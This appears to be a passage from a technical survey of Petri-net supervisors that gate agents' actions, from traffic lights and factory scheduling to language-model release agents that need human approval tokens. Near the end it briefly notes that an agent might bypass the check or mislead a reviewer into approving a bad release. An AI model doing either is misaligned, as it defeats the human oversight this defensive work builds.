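At the junction, no amount of computation helps, because K* itself is too small. The fault lies in the receiver, which changes a light without checking the others. The repair is to let it only ask for a green light. The net then gets two new places, Quiet and Request, with one token in Quiet at the start, and three new transitions:

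- "Request" is uncontrollable and moves the token from Quiet to the place Request.
- "Grant" turns the west–east light green. The receiver triggers it, but the wrapper can refuse it. It takes one token from Red *we* and one from Safe, puts one in Green *we*, and needs a token in Request, which it puts back.
- "Passed" is uncontrollable and moves the token from Request back to Quiet when the vehicle has gone.

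While a request is open, the other three groups should not get a new green light, and the agent should not end a west–east green phase. The designer therefore lets each of these four transitions fire only when there is a token in Quiet, which the transition takes and puts back. All four are the agent's own actions, so the wrapper can block them.

Each of the junction's five original markings can now occur with or without an open request, so there are ten reachable markings, none with two groups on green. The two uncontrollable transitions change no lights, so they never lead to a forbidden marking, and K* contains all ten. The recipe for monitor places is also valid again, because the wrapper can refuse every transition that takes a token from Safe.

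This works only if the city replaces the receiver. If someone redraws the net but the old receiver stays, the wrapper will wait for requests while the light changes by itself.

Gu and Zhu found a similar fault in a model of an agent that releases software. An incident can freeze all releases at any moment, and no release may go live during a freeze. In the first version, once a release had started, it went live without any further step. The computation kept 26 of the 30 reachable markings as safe, and 24 after the extra step for finishing, but the supervisor refused every start, so the agent could never release anything. Gu and Zhu then split the release into a preparation, which completes by itself, and a separate publication, which the wrapper can refuse. The new net has 32 reachable markings, and the supervisor has to exclude only the two forbidden ones. In both cases, the computation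 showed that the equipment needed to change.

### Disabling and forcing

Suppose the north–south light is green when a request arrives. The wrapper can block every new green light, but the vehicle cannot pass until the agent chooses GtoR(*sn*). The agent may instead leave the lights unchanged indefinitely, because a supervisor can withhold actions but cannot make the agent take one.

The requirement that a run can finish does not guarantee that the vehicle will get its green light. If "only *we* green" counts as finished, the supervisor is nonblocking, because GtoR(*sn*) followed by a grant leads there. This means only that the vehicle can still get its green light.

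The training loop partly solves this problem. An agent that learns with a mask has to choose one action from its list at every step. If the wrapper also removes "leave the lights unchanged" while a request is open and another group is green, the list contains only GtoR(*sn*). But the light stays green if the agent doesn't answer, for example because its program has crashed or because it is a language model that has stopped proposing actions.

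Reniers and Cai extend the theory with forcible events, which the supervisor can trigger before anything else happens. An event may be forcible without being controllable. One of their examples is landing a plane, which air traffic control can bring about but cannot prevent forever. A marking in the permitted set must now meet one of two conditions:

- No uncontrollable transition leads out of the set.
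- At least one forcible transition stays in the set, and the supervisor forces it before any transition that it cannot force.

Reniers and Cai prove that a most permissive supervisor still exists, although it can force only one of the suitable events at each step. During the computation, a marking is sometimes kept in the set only because a certain event can be forced there. If that event later turns out to lead to a removed marking, and no other forcible event is left, the first marking must also be removed.

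If GtoR(*sn*) is forcible, the supervisor can allow a north–south green light even with the original receiver. The marking "only *sn* green" meets the second condition, because GtoR(*sn*) leads to "all red". But the emergency event is possible as soon as the light turns green, so the supervisor has to force the light back to red before anything else happens. The north–south group then gets a green phase in which no car can cross. The model also assumes that the wrapper is always faster than the receiver, which somebody would have to verify on the hardware.

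Forcing works much better with requests and a clock. Reniers and Cai describe timed models in which a "tick" marks the passage of each unit of time. Nothing can stop a tick, but a forcible event can come before it. Suppose the north–south light may stay green for at most ten ticks after a request. The designer forbids every marking in which the light is still green after the eleventh tick. The agent can choose the best moment to change the light during those ten ticks. If the light is still green when they have passed, the supervisor forces GtoR(*sn*). Forcing lets the wrapper enforce a deadline, which disabling alone could not do.

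A weaker assumption is that the agent will not wait forever. In *Solving a Safety Game on the Unfolding of Safe Petri Nets*, Adobbati, Bernardinello and Pomello study a game in which the player may not keep one of its own transitions enabled indefinitely without firing it. At the junction, this rule would eventually end the green phase, though possibly hours later. The rule also makes safety harder to achieve. In one of their examples, the player has to choose between two actions before it knows what the environment will do, and either choice may be wrong, whereas a supervisor without the rule could wait.

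To force an action at a real junction, the wrapper must be able to send GtoR(*sn*) to the lights itself, whatever the agent has chosen. During training, a forced step replaces the agent's action, and this replacement depends on the open request and the number of ticks since that request arrived. The agent must therefore observe both, for the same reason it must observe the marking.

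## Approvals and budgets as tokens for agents that use software tools

A language model becomes an agent when a program around it carries out the tool calls it writes, such as running a test or deploying a new software version. Gu and Zhu use a Petri net to decide which of these calls the program carries out. Unlike the reinforcement-learning agents described so far, their model does not learn while the net restricts it. They assume that somebody else has already trained it, and use it only to propose actions. The error message after a refusal may influence the model's next proposal, but the model receives no reward and its parameters do not change.

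### The agentic execution Petri net

An agentic execution Petri net, as Gu and Zhu define it, is a coloured net with three labels on every transition:

- the action, which is the name of a tool or a message
- the party responsible for it, which is an agent, a human or the environment
- whether the program can refuse it

The second label stops the agent from approving its own work. The program matches a proposal only with transitions that belong to the agent making it, and "approve" belongs to the reviewer. *Concordat* (2026) describes software with a similar division, in which the model can request a human decision but only an approver outside the model can make it. Approval and rejection are separate transitions in that software.

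A tool call runs only if it matches one of the agent's transitions, that transition is enabled, the supervisor permits it, and the call's arguments pass a separate check. The program blocks a request to deploy if the approval token is missing, no matter how the model phrases the request.

Gu and Zhu call their tokens "marks" because a language model's units of text are also called tokens. Each mark stands for a fact the process depends on, such as an approval, a unit of budget or a passed test.

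### Two approvals and three attempted deployments

The monitor place for unused approvals, described earlier, is enough to enforce the rule that deployments never exceed approvals. In this example it starts empty:

| Step | Event | Unused approvals before | Result | Unused approvals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reviewer approves | 0 | the place gains a token | 1 |
| 2 | The agent proposes a deployment | 1 | the deployment runs | 0 |
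| 3 | The agent proposes a deployment | 0 | the program refuses | 0 |
| 4 | The reviewer approves | 0 | the place gains a token | 1 |
| 5 | The agent proposes a deployment | 1 | the deployment runs | 0 |

Two of the agent's three attempts succeeded. The rule holds after every step. If the program had allowed the deployment in step 3 in expectation of a second approval, there would have been three deployments and two approvals after step 5.

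The result depends on the deployment using up its token. If the transition only tested for a token and put it back, like the earlier step that needs a machine to be on, step 3 would succeed, and so would any number of later deployments. An ordinary "approved" flag in a program works this way, because reading it does not change it.

For each condition, the designer has to choose whether an action consumes it or only tests it. In the release agent that Gu and Zhu use as their main example, starting a rollout consumes the approval and a slot in a scheduled release period. It only tests that no incident has frozen releases, since a rollout does not use up that condition.

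An approval should also apply to only one version of the software. The reviewer's token can carry a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the approved files, and the deployment transition can require that the files to be released have the same digest. The counting rule then holds for each version separately.

Budgets work the same way. A limit of 20 tool calls is a place with 20 tokens, and each call removes one. *Token Budgets* (2026), where "tokens" are units of text, catalogues 63 incidents in which language-model agents overran their budgets, so such limits have practical uses. When one agent hands work to another, *Concordat* deducts the second agent's allowance from the first agent's budget, so they cannot both use it. A Petri net can represent this by moving tokens from the first agent's place to the second's. A budget can run out when a task is half finished, so the designer still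 needs to compute a nonblocking supervisor.

The net may also lack a transition for a legitimate step. In *ToolFence* (2026), another system that authorizes tool calls with a Petri net, a call refused for this reason can become a pending proposal. The proposal changes neither the rules nor the marking until a trusted program or a separate language model approves it. Adding rules this way is convenient, but each new rule may invalidate earlier proofs.

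### The cost of repeated refusals

In the classical theory of supervisors, a disabled event does not happen. A language model, however, may respond to a refusal by proposing something else or the same thing again. Each proposal requires an inference call (one run of the model), which takes time and costs money. Gu and Zhu therefore measure a supervisor's intrusiveness, meaning how much it hinders the agent, by counting either refusals or inference calls.

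The calculation assumes that the probabilities of the agent's proposals depend only on the marking. A refusal doesn't change the marking, so the agent draws its next proposal from the same probabilities.

The smallest example has a start, a room and a goal. From the start, the agent proposes to enter the room with probability a, and otherwise proposes to go directly to the goal. In the room, it proposes a forbidden action with probability b, and otherwise proposes the exit, which leads to the goal. The program can refuse any of the four actions.

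The room itself is safe, so the most permissive safe supervisor lets the agent in and refuses only the forbidden action. A stricter supervisor also refuses entry. Both are safe, and under both the agent can reach the goal. The expected numbers of inference calls are:

- Most permissive: 1 + a/(1 − b). The first call always succeeds. With probability a it leads into the room, where the agent needs 1/(1 − b) calls on average before it proposes the exit.
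- Stricter: 1/(1 − a). The agent stays at the start until it proposes the direct route.

The stricter supervisor needs fewer calls exactly when b is greater than a. With a = 0.5, for example:

| b | Most permissive supervisor | Stricter supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 calls | 2 calls |
| 0.5 | 2 calls | 2 calls |
| 0.9 | 6 calls | 2 calls |
| 0.99 | 51 calls | 2 calls |

As b approaches 1, the gap grows without limit. In practice, an operator would cap the number of calls, and the gap would then appear as a difference in failure rates. With a cap of ten calls and b = 0.99, about 46% of runs fail under the most permissive supervisor and 0.1% under the stricter one.

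At any given marking, refusing as few proposals as possible still uses the fewest calls. The stricter supervisor saves calls only because it keeps the agent away from a marking where most of the agent's proposals would fail.

### Comparing expected costs before and after an action

The general rule compares two expected costs. Let J(M) be the lowest expected cost of finishing the task from the marking M. A refusal costs 1, and an admitted call costs c, which is 1 if the designer counts all calls and 0 if the designer counts only refusals. If the transition t leads from M to M′, the supervisor should refuse it exactly when

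c + J(M′) > 1 + J(M).

The left side is the expected cost of letting the call run, and the right side is the expected cost of refusing it and waiting for another proposal from the same marking.

When the room has a = 0.5, b = 0.9 and c = 1, finishing takes 10 calls on average from the room and 2 from the start. The total is therefore 1 + 10 = 11 if the supervisor lets the agent in and 1 + 2 = 3 if it refuses, so it refuses. With b = 0.2, the totals are 2.25 and 2.625, so it lets the agent in.

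J(M) depends on what the supervisor will refuse, so a program has to calculate the costs for all markings together. Gu and Zhu prove that this calculation has exactly one solution, and that a computer can find it in time polynomial in the number of reachable markings. A second program can check the solution without information about how the first one found it. Several supervisors may have the same lowest cost, and the rule gives the most permissive of them.

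The probabilities are only estimates of the agent's habits, but errors in them cannot make the supervisor unsafe. The rule can only remove actions from the set that the most permissive safe supervisor allows, and every action in that set is safe whatever the agent's habits are.

A wrong estimate can still waste many calls. Suppose an engineer estimates a = 0.5 and b = 0.99 for the room, when the true values are 0.99 and 0.01. The rule then blocks an agent that almost always proposes to enter and would have left almost immediately. The task takes 100 calls on average instead of 2.

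If the estimate gives every permitted action a nonzero probability, the resulting supervisor still leaves a way to finish. An actual run will also finish with probability 1 if the real agent follows a fixed policy that sometimes proposes each permitted action, and the environment behaves similarly. Language models may not meet these conditions. One that keeps repeating the same refused call will never finish, and another may stop after the first error. The calculated costs depend on such behavior, but safety does not.

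The calculation also assumes that the agent cannot see the supervisor's list of permitted actions. An agent that saw the list could propose only permitted actions, much as a mask ensures for the traffic agent, and would lose little to refusals. Gu and Zhu keep the list hidden partly because refusals can reveal protected information. By contrast, when *MENTOR* (2026) blocks a call, it names a call that has to come first or suggests corrected arguments. This advice should save retries, but the agent's proposals would then depend on the supervisor, and the formula above would no longer hold.

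### The release agent and the threshold of 43/60

The release agent's net has 20 places and 18 transitions in the version where the program can refuse publication after a rollout has started. The agent plans a patch and then must run tests and a security scan, in either order, before requesting a human review.

Gu and Zhu give the agent one bad habit. After the tests, if the scan is still pending, it asks to start the rollout with probability h and proposes the scan otherwise. The program refuses this early request because there is no approval. The agent's other habits are as follows:

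- While both checks are pending, it proposes each with probability 0.425 and makes an invalid proposal with probability 0.15.
- After the scan, it proposes the tests with probability 0.85 and makes an invalid proposal with probability 0.15.

The scan and the tests are safe in either order, so the most permissive supervisor allows both orders. The first check then takes 1/0.85 proposals on average. Half the time the scan comes first, and the tests then take another 1/0.85 proposals on average. Otherwise the tests come first, and the scan then takes an average of 1/(1 − h).

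A supervisor can instead insist on the scan first. The scan then takes 1/0.425 proposals, because the program refuses the tests until it is done, and the tests take 1/0.85. Fixing the order saves proposals when

1/0.85 + ½ · 1/0.85 + ½ · 1/(1 − h) > 1/0.425 + 1/0.85.

This simplifies to 1/(1 − h) > 60/17, or h > 43/60, which is about 0.72. The expected number of proposals for both checks, including the two that succeed, is:

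| h | Either order | Scan first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2.35 | 3.53 |
| 0.50 | 2.76 | 3.53 |
| 43/60 | 3.53 | 3.53 |
| 0.90 | 6.76 | 3.53 |
| 0.98 | 26.76 | 3.53 |

One monitor place is enough to fix the order. It starts empty, the scan adds a token and the tests take it.

Where the early requests occur matters as much as how often they occur. If the agent also asks for an early rollout after the scan, with the same probability, neither order is better and the supervisor allows both. With h = 0.9, the early requests then cause about 8.8 extra refusals, and no safe supervisor that lets the agent finish can reduce that number.

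The threshold applies only to this imagined agent. If the agent made no invalid proposals, the same calculation would give 2/3 instead of 43/60. Gu and Zhu chose the probabilities as an illustration and did not measure them on a language model.

The penalties the designer sets can also have surprising effects. In the basic version, abandoning a rollout during a freeze carries no penalty beyond that of the call itself. If the designer raises this penalty above about 6.3 times the penalty for a refusal, the supervisor refuses to let the agent abandon the rollout. The agent then keeps making proposals and being refused until the freeze ends. This is still safe, because the program also refuses publication during a freeze.

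### What Gu and Zhu proved and what they tested

Gu and Zhu's safety proof holds for every sequence of proposals and extends to the real software under four assumptions. The cost results are also proven, but only for agents and environments with the assumed probabilities.

Gu and Zhu tested the system only in simulation, with a script making the proposals instead of a live language model and no real deployment tools. The script usually proposed the correct next step, but with probability 0.15 it proposed a legitimate step two places too early. It also inserted extra deployment requests at rates from 0% to 50%. They ran the simulation 10,000 times at each rate, with at most 60 proposals per run.

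Without a check, about 15% of runs included an unapproved deployment even when there were no extra requests. A simulated content filter did no better in that setting, because it screened for suspicious requests and the early requests were honest mistakes. With the net, no run included an unapproved deployment and every task finished. The net refused about 1.5 early but harmless proposals per run.

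The first result follows from the design, since the deployment transition is never enabled without an approval token. The second is largely due to the script, which continues to the next step after a refusal. Its reviewers always approve, and no incident ever freezes releases. The experiment also never tested the supervisor, because the only enabled transition the supervisor refuses on this net is publication during a freeze, which the script never proposed.

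Real agents may cope less well with refusals. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) survey 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*. One study blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents that carried out transactions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they went on to take other unsafe actions. Dantas and colleagues call for a replication of this single result. A test of the net with a live model should therefore count completed tasks as well as refused calls.

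### Checkers that compile rules into finite automata

Someone has to draw the net for a release agent, but many developers already define their agents' workflows as graphs in software. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that automatically extracts such graphs from four common frameworks and looks for structural mistakes, such as a step with no way forward. The program also translates rules about the order of events into finite automata and checks them against every path in the graph before the agent runs. The same automata can monitor the agent while it runs.

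Xavier and colleagues tested the program on 18 workflows with 5 to 12 steps each. Five had structural defects, and ten had no step for a human, although some of these may not have needed one. The researchers wrote the workflows and included typical mistakes on purpose, so the figures don't show how common such defects are. In one workflow, the program found a missing human review that ten random runs had not revealed. Structural checks of an artificial graph with 5,000 steps took about 105 milliseconds.

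All 15 of their example rules fit the seven forms that the program's rule language allows. This is weak evidence that the language is sufficient, since the same team designed both, as Xavier and colleagues acknowledge. One of the rules shows what the language lacks. It concerns approvals for deployments, but it requires an approval after each deployment and before the next one. It therefore disagrees with the monitor place on some simple sequences:

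| Sequence | Net with the monitor place | Agentproof's deployment rule |
|---|---|---|
| deploy | refuses the deployment | finds no violation |
| approve, deploy, deploy | refuses the second deployment | reports the second deployment |
| approve, approve, deploy, deploy | allows both deployments | reports the second deployment |

The language has no operators for past events, so it cannot directly require that an approval come first. A separate check can verify that every path to a deployment includes a human step. But it does not count approvals, so a workflow that loops back to the deployment after a single approval would pass.

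A finite automaton with two states can require a new approval before every deployment if at most one approval may be unused at a time. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes a checker whose rules can refer to permissions and counters. Agentproof's main advantage is that it extracts its model automatically, so nobody has to draw one by hand, though the extraction can make mistakes. In one framework, for example, it recognizes a human step by the word "human" in the step's name.

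### Checkers in which a language model judges compliance

Some rules depend on the meaning of a conversation. A company may require that a customer agree to a charge before an agent makes it, and a net cannot determine from the customer's message whether they agreed. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) leaves this judgment to a second language model. A language model first turns the company's written policy into a workflow graph. Before the agent answers each message, the second model reads the conversation, finds the first uncompleted step in the graph, and tells the agent what to do next. Ordinary code stores the position in the graph.

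The test used τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, with GPT 5.4 as both the agent and the judge. The table gives the share of tasks that the agent completed correctly in all four attempts. The middle column is for PolicyGuard, an earlier system that checks only calls that change data.

| Domain | Tasks | No checker | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
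| Retail | 114 | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 114 | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

The average over the three domains rose from 42% without a checker to 62% with PolicyGuide. Most of the gain came from telecom, where 27 of the policy's 50 requirements prescribe an order of steps, compared with 2 of 43 in airline and 1 of 28 in retail. The gains in retail were not statistically significant.

Another experiment supports keeping the record of progress outside the agent, as a wrapper does with the marking. When Kang and colleagues put the graph in the agent's instructions and removed the second model, the agent succeeded on 32.5% of 40 telecom tasks. The full system succeeded on 67.5%, and an agent without the graph succeeded on 25%. In retail, giving the agent the graph alone reduced success from 57.5% to 35%.

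Kang and colleagues also checked whether the telecom agents had followed the correct procedure. With PolicyGuide, 56.2% of 160 runs completed the task and took every required step in order, compared with 17.5% without a checker. The other 44% of runs with PolicyGuide failed the task or broke the procedure. Because PolicyGuide only gives advice and the second model's judgments can be wrong, Kang and colleagues claim no formal guarantee and recommend against using it as the only control for high-stakes actions.

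The second model cost between $0.34 and $0.56 per task, and tasks took about 5.5 to 5.8 times as long. A net with a precomputed supervisor only requires looking up the current marking in a table, but somebody has to translate the policy into a net correctly, which is difficult to automate. On one benchmark in the survey by Dantas and colleagues, language models translated at most 34.2% of written descriptions into a formal planning language with the correct meaning. Kang and colleagues checked their generated graphs by hand.

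In *MENTOR*, a language model labels information that arrives as ordinary text, and a deterministic program then decides whether each tool call may run. A Petri net could use such labels too, for example by adding a token when the model labels a customer's message as agreement to a charge. The net would ensure that each agreement permits only one charge, but it could not correct a mistaken label.

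## Petri nets with learning agents in factory scheduling

Factory scheduling is probably where researchers combine Petri nets and learning agents most often. Many jobs run at once and compete for the same machines, vehicles and tools, so one part that cannot move on may block several others. A Petri net can describe this competition and blocking without listing every marking. According to *Dynamic Scheduling for Flexible Manufacturing Systems Based on Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lee and DiCesare were the first, in 1994, to schedule such factories by applying A* search to a net's reachability graph. A* is a standard method for finding the shortest path through a graph. Such a search has to start again whenever an order arrives or a machine breaks down, whereas a trained agent only has to choose the next step.

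The standard task is the job-shop scheduling problem. Each job is a fixed sequence of operations, and each operation needs a particular machine for a known time. A machine can do only one operation at a time. The usual goal is to minimize the makespan, which is the time until the last job finishes.

### Two parts, two machines and a deadlock

Suppose a workshop has a lathe and a milling machine. A shaft has to go to the lathe and then the mill, and a flange has to go to the mill and then the lathe. There is no shelf, so each part stays on its machine until the next machine is free.

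The net has ten places. Each part has a token that moves between four of them: "waiting", "on lathe", "on mill" and "done". The other two places, "lathe free" and "mill free", hold a token while the machine is empty. There are six transitions:

| Transition | Takes a token from each of | Puts a token in each of |
|---|---|---|
| Load the shaft | shaft waiting, lathe free | shaft on lathe |
| Move the shaft | shaft on lathe, mill free | shaft on mill, lathe free |
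| Finish the shaft | shaft on mill | shaft done, mill free |
| Load the flange | flange waiting, mill free | flange on mill |
| Move the flange | flange on mill, lathe free | flange on lathe, mill free |
| Finish the flange | flange on lathe | flange done, lathe free |

At the start, both parts are waiting and both machines are free, so the mask lets the agent load either part. Suppose the agent loads the shaft. If we ignore processing times, the mask now lets it move the shaft to the mill or load the flange. If it loads the flange, the shaft needs a token in "mill free" and the flange needs one in "lathe free", but both places are empty. No transition is enabled, so neither part will ever be finished.

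Both steps were enabled when the agent chose them. A reward for keeping machines busy would even encourage the second, which puts both machines to work.

The net has 13 reachable markings, and a supervisor only has to exclude the deadlock. One monitor place can do this by enforcing the limit

shaft on lathe + flange on mill ≤ 1, where the flange has not yet been on the lathe.

The condition after the comma always holds because the flange visits the mill first. But with this limit, one part must leave the workshop before the other can enter. If every operation takes ten minutes, the makespan is 40 minutes. A shelf with room for one part also prevents the deadlock and lets the parts swap machines after ten minutes, so the makespan falls to 20. Whether a factory's net can deadlock therefore depends largely on how much storage the net includes.

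### What the nets model and what the agents decide

*Introducing PetriRL* (Lassoued and Schwung, 2024) models the job shop as a coloured Petri net. Each operation is a token whose colour indicates the machine it needs. The agent can assign an operation only if a token of the right colour is ready and the machine is idle. The token then stays in the machine's place for the processing time. An automatic transition then removes it and frees the machine.

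The program consults the agent only when an idle machine could start an operation, which happened in 9% of the simulated time steps. The agent can then start an operation or wait for a better job. It learns with a masked version of PPO, and its reward is the share of machines in use, minus a small deduction for waiting.

Two studies from January 2026 extend this net. Lassoued, Lier and Schwung add random job arrivals and machine failures. One place holds the planned jobs, and a transition releases them at random times. When a machine fails, the program disables the transition that starts operations on it. An operation in progress pauses until the repair is finished.

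Lassoued, Baheti and colleagues add vehicles and shared tools. The agent chooses the next job and the vehicle that will carry it, so 15 jobs and two vehicles give it 17 actions. Choosing a job creates two tokens, one for the workpiece and one for the tool request. The machine can start only when both have arrived. Vehicles often have to drive empty to their next pickup, so the program copies the net and simulates the agent's upcoming choices to decide where to send them. On ten small problems, this reduced the average makespan from 112 to 102.

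The June 2026 study *Dynamic Scheduling for Flexible Manufacturing Systems Based on Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives each production line its own agent. Each agent observes only its own line and the machines it shares with others. During training, a shared value network receives all the agents' observations. New orders, cancellations and machine failures add or remove tokens.

Each action is one of the composite events mentioned earlier, in which the program fires any transitions needed to enable the main transition before firing it. In an example with two job types and five jobs of each type, combining transitions reduced the number of decision steps from 20 to 11 and the makespan from 323 to 287.

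### Results against other scheduling methods

The studies mostly compare their agents with dispatching rules, such as "take the job with the shortest processing time". Some compare them with metaheuristics, general search methods that improve candidate schedules over many rounds.

| Problems | Compared with | Agent's makespan |
|---|---|---|
| Job shop, 8 problems | best of six rules for each problem | 2.5% to 19.2% shorter |
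| Job shop with failures, 20 small problems | average of 12 rules | 3.0% shorter |
| Job shop with failures, 8 larger sizes | average of 12 rules | 1.1% shorter |
| Vehicles, 10 small problems | a metaheuristic | 5.5% longer |
| Vehicles, 8 large problems | the same metaheuristic, limited to ten minutes | 17% to 29% shorter |
| Vehicles and tools, 8 large problems | the same metaheuristic, limited to ten minutes | 28% to 44% shorter |
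| Several agents, 20 problems | each of four rules | 8% to 14% shorter on average |

In the first six rows, the rules and the metaheuristic chose from the same enabled transitions as the agent, so these results measure how well the agent chooses, not how much the net helps.

The 2024 results need some caution because Lassoued and Schwung trained the agent on the same eight problems that appear in the table, the first of each size in a standard collection by Taillard. On randomly generated problems, the agent's schedules ranged from 0.3% longer to 23.2% shorter than those of the best rule.

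They also compared the agent with three other learning methods and four metaheuristics. It beat all three learning methods on six of the eight problems, and all four metaheuristics on six. But the metaheuristics' figures are suspicious. On both problems with 50 jobs, each of the six simple rules produced a shorter schedule than any metaheuristic did, even though a metaheuristic searches through many schedules. Taillard also published flow-shop problems, in which all jobs visit the machines in the same order. The metaheuristics' figures may come from those problems, in which case comparing the agent with them is meaningless.

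The agent's gains are small when machines can fail. For a fair comparison, Lassoued, Lier and Schwung ran each method 100 times with the same random events. On the small problems, the agent did 0.8% better on average than the best rule for each problem. It beat the best rule on seven of the 20 problems, three times by no more than 0.2 time steps, and tied with it on 12. On the larger problems, at least one rule beat the agent at two of the eight sizes. When jobs also arrived at random, the agent's average advantage over the rules was about 2%.

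When the scheduling problem includes vehicles, the main advantage of the agent by Lassoued, Baheti and colleagues is speed. On the small problems, the agent averaged 0.24 seconds and the metaheuristic averaged 217 seconds. The metaheuristic needed 31 hours on a problem with 15 jobs and 15 machines, so a ten-minute limit puts it at a severe disadvantage. The agent's times do not include training. A factory that has to reschedule several times a day would benefit from a trained agent, while one that plans once a week might do better with a long search.

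The agents in the multi-agent study achieved the shortest average makespan on all 20 problems, and on 16 more with additional production lines and resources. They needed less than half a second per decision. The study did not test any metaheuristics, so it shows only that the agents beat simple rules.

### Learning with and without a mask

Lassoued and Schwung found that only about 10% of actions were enabled at any moment, far fewer than at the traffic junction. With a mask, their agent completed a problem with 15 jobs and 15 machines in 225 decisions, one for each operation, while the unmasked agent still needed about 2,200 after three million training steps. Random choices would need about 2,250 if one action in ten is enabled, so the unmasked agent had hardly learned which actions were enabled. On a problem with 30 jobs and 20 machines, the masked agent needed 625 decisions, and the unmasked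 one did not learn at all.

This result is strong evidence that the mask reduces wasted attempts, but it does not show how much the mask shortens the schedule, because Lassoued and Schwung counted decisions in this test and did not report makespans.

The test by Lassoued, Lier and Schwung is more informative in this respect, because their reward is the negative makespan. The masked agent's reward rose steadily, while the unmasked agent's fluctuated and ended lower. However, whenever the unmasked agent chose an impossible action, the program carried out a random possible one instead, which may explain some of the agent's poor results. The test also covers only one problem.

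Lassoued, Baheti and colleagues similarly report that the reward settled after about 200,000 steps with a mask but remained lower and unstable without one. The multi-agent study tested the parts of its reward separately but did not train any agents without a mask.

The agents' individual masks do not stop two agents from claiming the same free machine at once. The program then rejects the combined action and penalizes all the agents, so they have to learn to avoid such conflicts by trial and error.

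### Deadlock and verification

None of the four studies reports verifying its net.

| Study | Learning compared with and without a mask? | Treatment of deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Lassoued and Schwung | yes | no analysis, but finished parts do not block machines |
| Lassoued, Lier and Schwung | yes | no analysis, but finished parts do not block machines |
| Lassoued, Baheti and colleagues | yes | no analysis, although jobs share single tools |
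| *Dynamic Scheduling for Flexible Manufacturing Systems Based on Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* | no | a penalty for failing to finish |

The first two nets assume that there is always room for a finished part, so the deadlock of the shaft and the flange cannot occur in them, but a real workshop may run out of room. Shared tools make it harder to judge whether a deadlock can occur, because a tool may sit idle at one machine while a job elsewhere waits for it. A proof that such waits can never form a cycle would be useful.

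The study with several agents uses a net in which jobs can block machines. In its main example, jobs of the first type go to machine R1, then to R2 or R3, and then to R4. Jobs of the second type go to R4, then R3, and then R1. If a job of the first type is on R3 and one of the second type is on R4, each needs the other's machine and neither can move. The agent can avoid this by sending the first job to R2 instead.

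The mask always allows waiting, so after a deadlock the agents wait until the episode reaches its step limit and then receive a large penalty. The agents eventually learned to finish every run of this example. The researchers say that combining transitions makes deadlocks rarer, but they do not claim that it prevents them entirely. With one job of each type, the net has only 26 reachable markings, so a designer could list them all to find the deadlock and have a supervisor block it before training.

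The same study cites earlier work by Drakaki and Tzionas, who combined a coloured, timed net with reinforcement learning and analysed its state space to verify that the net was live and free of deadlocks.

Machine failures can cause deadlocks in a net that is otherwise live. Bagheri and colleagues model a failure as an uncontrollable transition that moves a machine's token to a repair place, and a second transition returns it. Their method computes a different set of monitor places for each number of failed machines of the same type. If all machines of that type have failed, no new job may enter a production line that needs them. The method assumes that only one type of machine can fail, and only while idle, so it would need changes to cover the failures that Lassoued, Lier and Schwung simulate, which can happen during an operation.

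### Infeasible and unsafe actions

In the factory studies, a forbidden action is mostly one that the factory could not carry out at all, such as starting work on a part that has not arrived. In the 2024 simulation, choosing such an action changed nothing, so the mask only prevented a wasted decision. At the traffic junction, by contrast, the lights could carry out a forbidden action, and cars might collide. The factory studies therefore provide almost no evidence about safety. They do support the claim that masks help agents learn when few actions are possible and, to a lesser extent, the claim that the trained agents produce good schedules quickly.

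The same rule can matter for safety in a real factory. If a robot tries to load a part onto an occupied machine, it may damage both. The place "lathe free" protects the equipment only if its token is correct. The simulation guarantees this, but on a real shop floor a part may be stuck in the lathe after the program has recorded its removal.

Blocking work on a failed machine comes closest to a safety rule in these studies. But the simulator causes the failure, so the mask changes immediately. A real machine may run with a damaged bearing for an hour before anyone notices, and the mask would allow new work on it until then.

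An action can also be feasible but unsafe, such as starting a machine that is free and has the right part ready while a technician is reaching inside. The nets in these studies do not represent people, so their masks would allow this. A designer could add a place called "guard door closed" and require a token there before the start transition can fire. Training could continue as before, but a safety test would have to include late sensor signals and doors that open during an operation, and count how often the machine runs when it should not.

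## What a verified net guarantees about the agent and what it does not

A place called "guard door closed" protects a technician only if its token disappears when the door opens. Every guarantee taken from a Petri net depends on conditions of this sort. No policy, trained or untrained, can break a safety property if all of the following are true:

- The net has the property, so no sequence of permitted firings leads to a forbidden marking.
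- The net matches the running system at the start and after every step.
- Every action that could affect the property passes through the check.
- The net models every event outside the agent's control that could affect the property, and the wrapper fires the right transition when such an event occurs.

### Why the agent's inner workings do not matter

The proof covers every sequence of firings the net permits, and a policy can only pick among these sequences, so the proof holds however the agent chooses.

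At the junction, the proof covers the net's nine places and eight transitions, so nobody has to verify the neural network. This avoids a common objection to formal verification in AI. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, points out that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too large for today's verification tools. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a wider family of methods with the same advantage. If a proof shows that a system's behavior is safe relative to a model of the world, the guarantee holds even if nobody can interpret the system.

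The agent can still affect whether the proof's conditions hold. For example, a language model might bypass the check from a command line or write a misleading summary that persuades a reviewer to approve a bad release. The proof is the same for every agent, but its conditions may be less likely to hold when the agent is more capable.

### Four assumptions that carry safety to the running system

Gu and Zhu state the conditions formally. Let x be the complete state of the running system, which for the junction includes the lamps, the wiring and the cars. A relation R contains the pairs (x, M) in which the marking M counts as a correct description of x. They make four assumptions:

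- **A1, initial correspondence.** The pair (x₀, M₀) is in R.
- **A2, step simulation.** Suppose (x, M) is in R and the system moves to x′. If the step is an admitted action or an observed event with the transition t, then (x′, M + C(·,t)) is in R. If the step is internal, such as the agent's own reasoning, then (x′, M) is in R.
- **A3, safety reflection.** If (x, M) is in R and M is not forbidden, then x is safe.
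- **A4, complete mediation.** Every step of the system is one of those in A2. In particular, (a) every consequential action that the agent causes happens only after the check has admitted it, and (b) every external event is authenticated and fires an uncontrollable transition that is enabled at the current marking.

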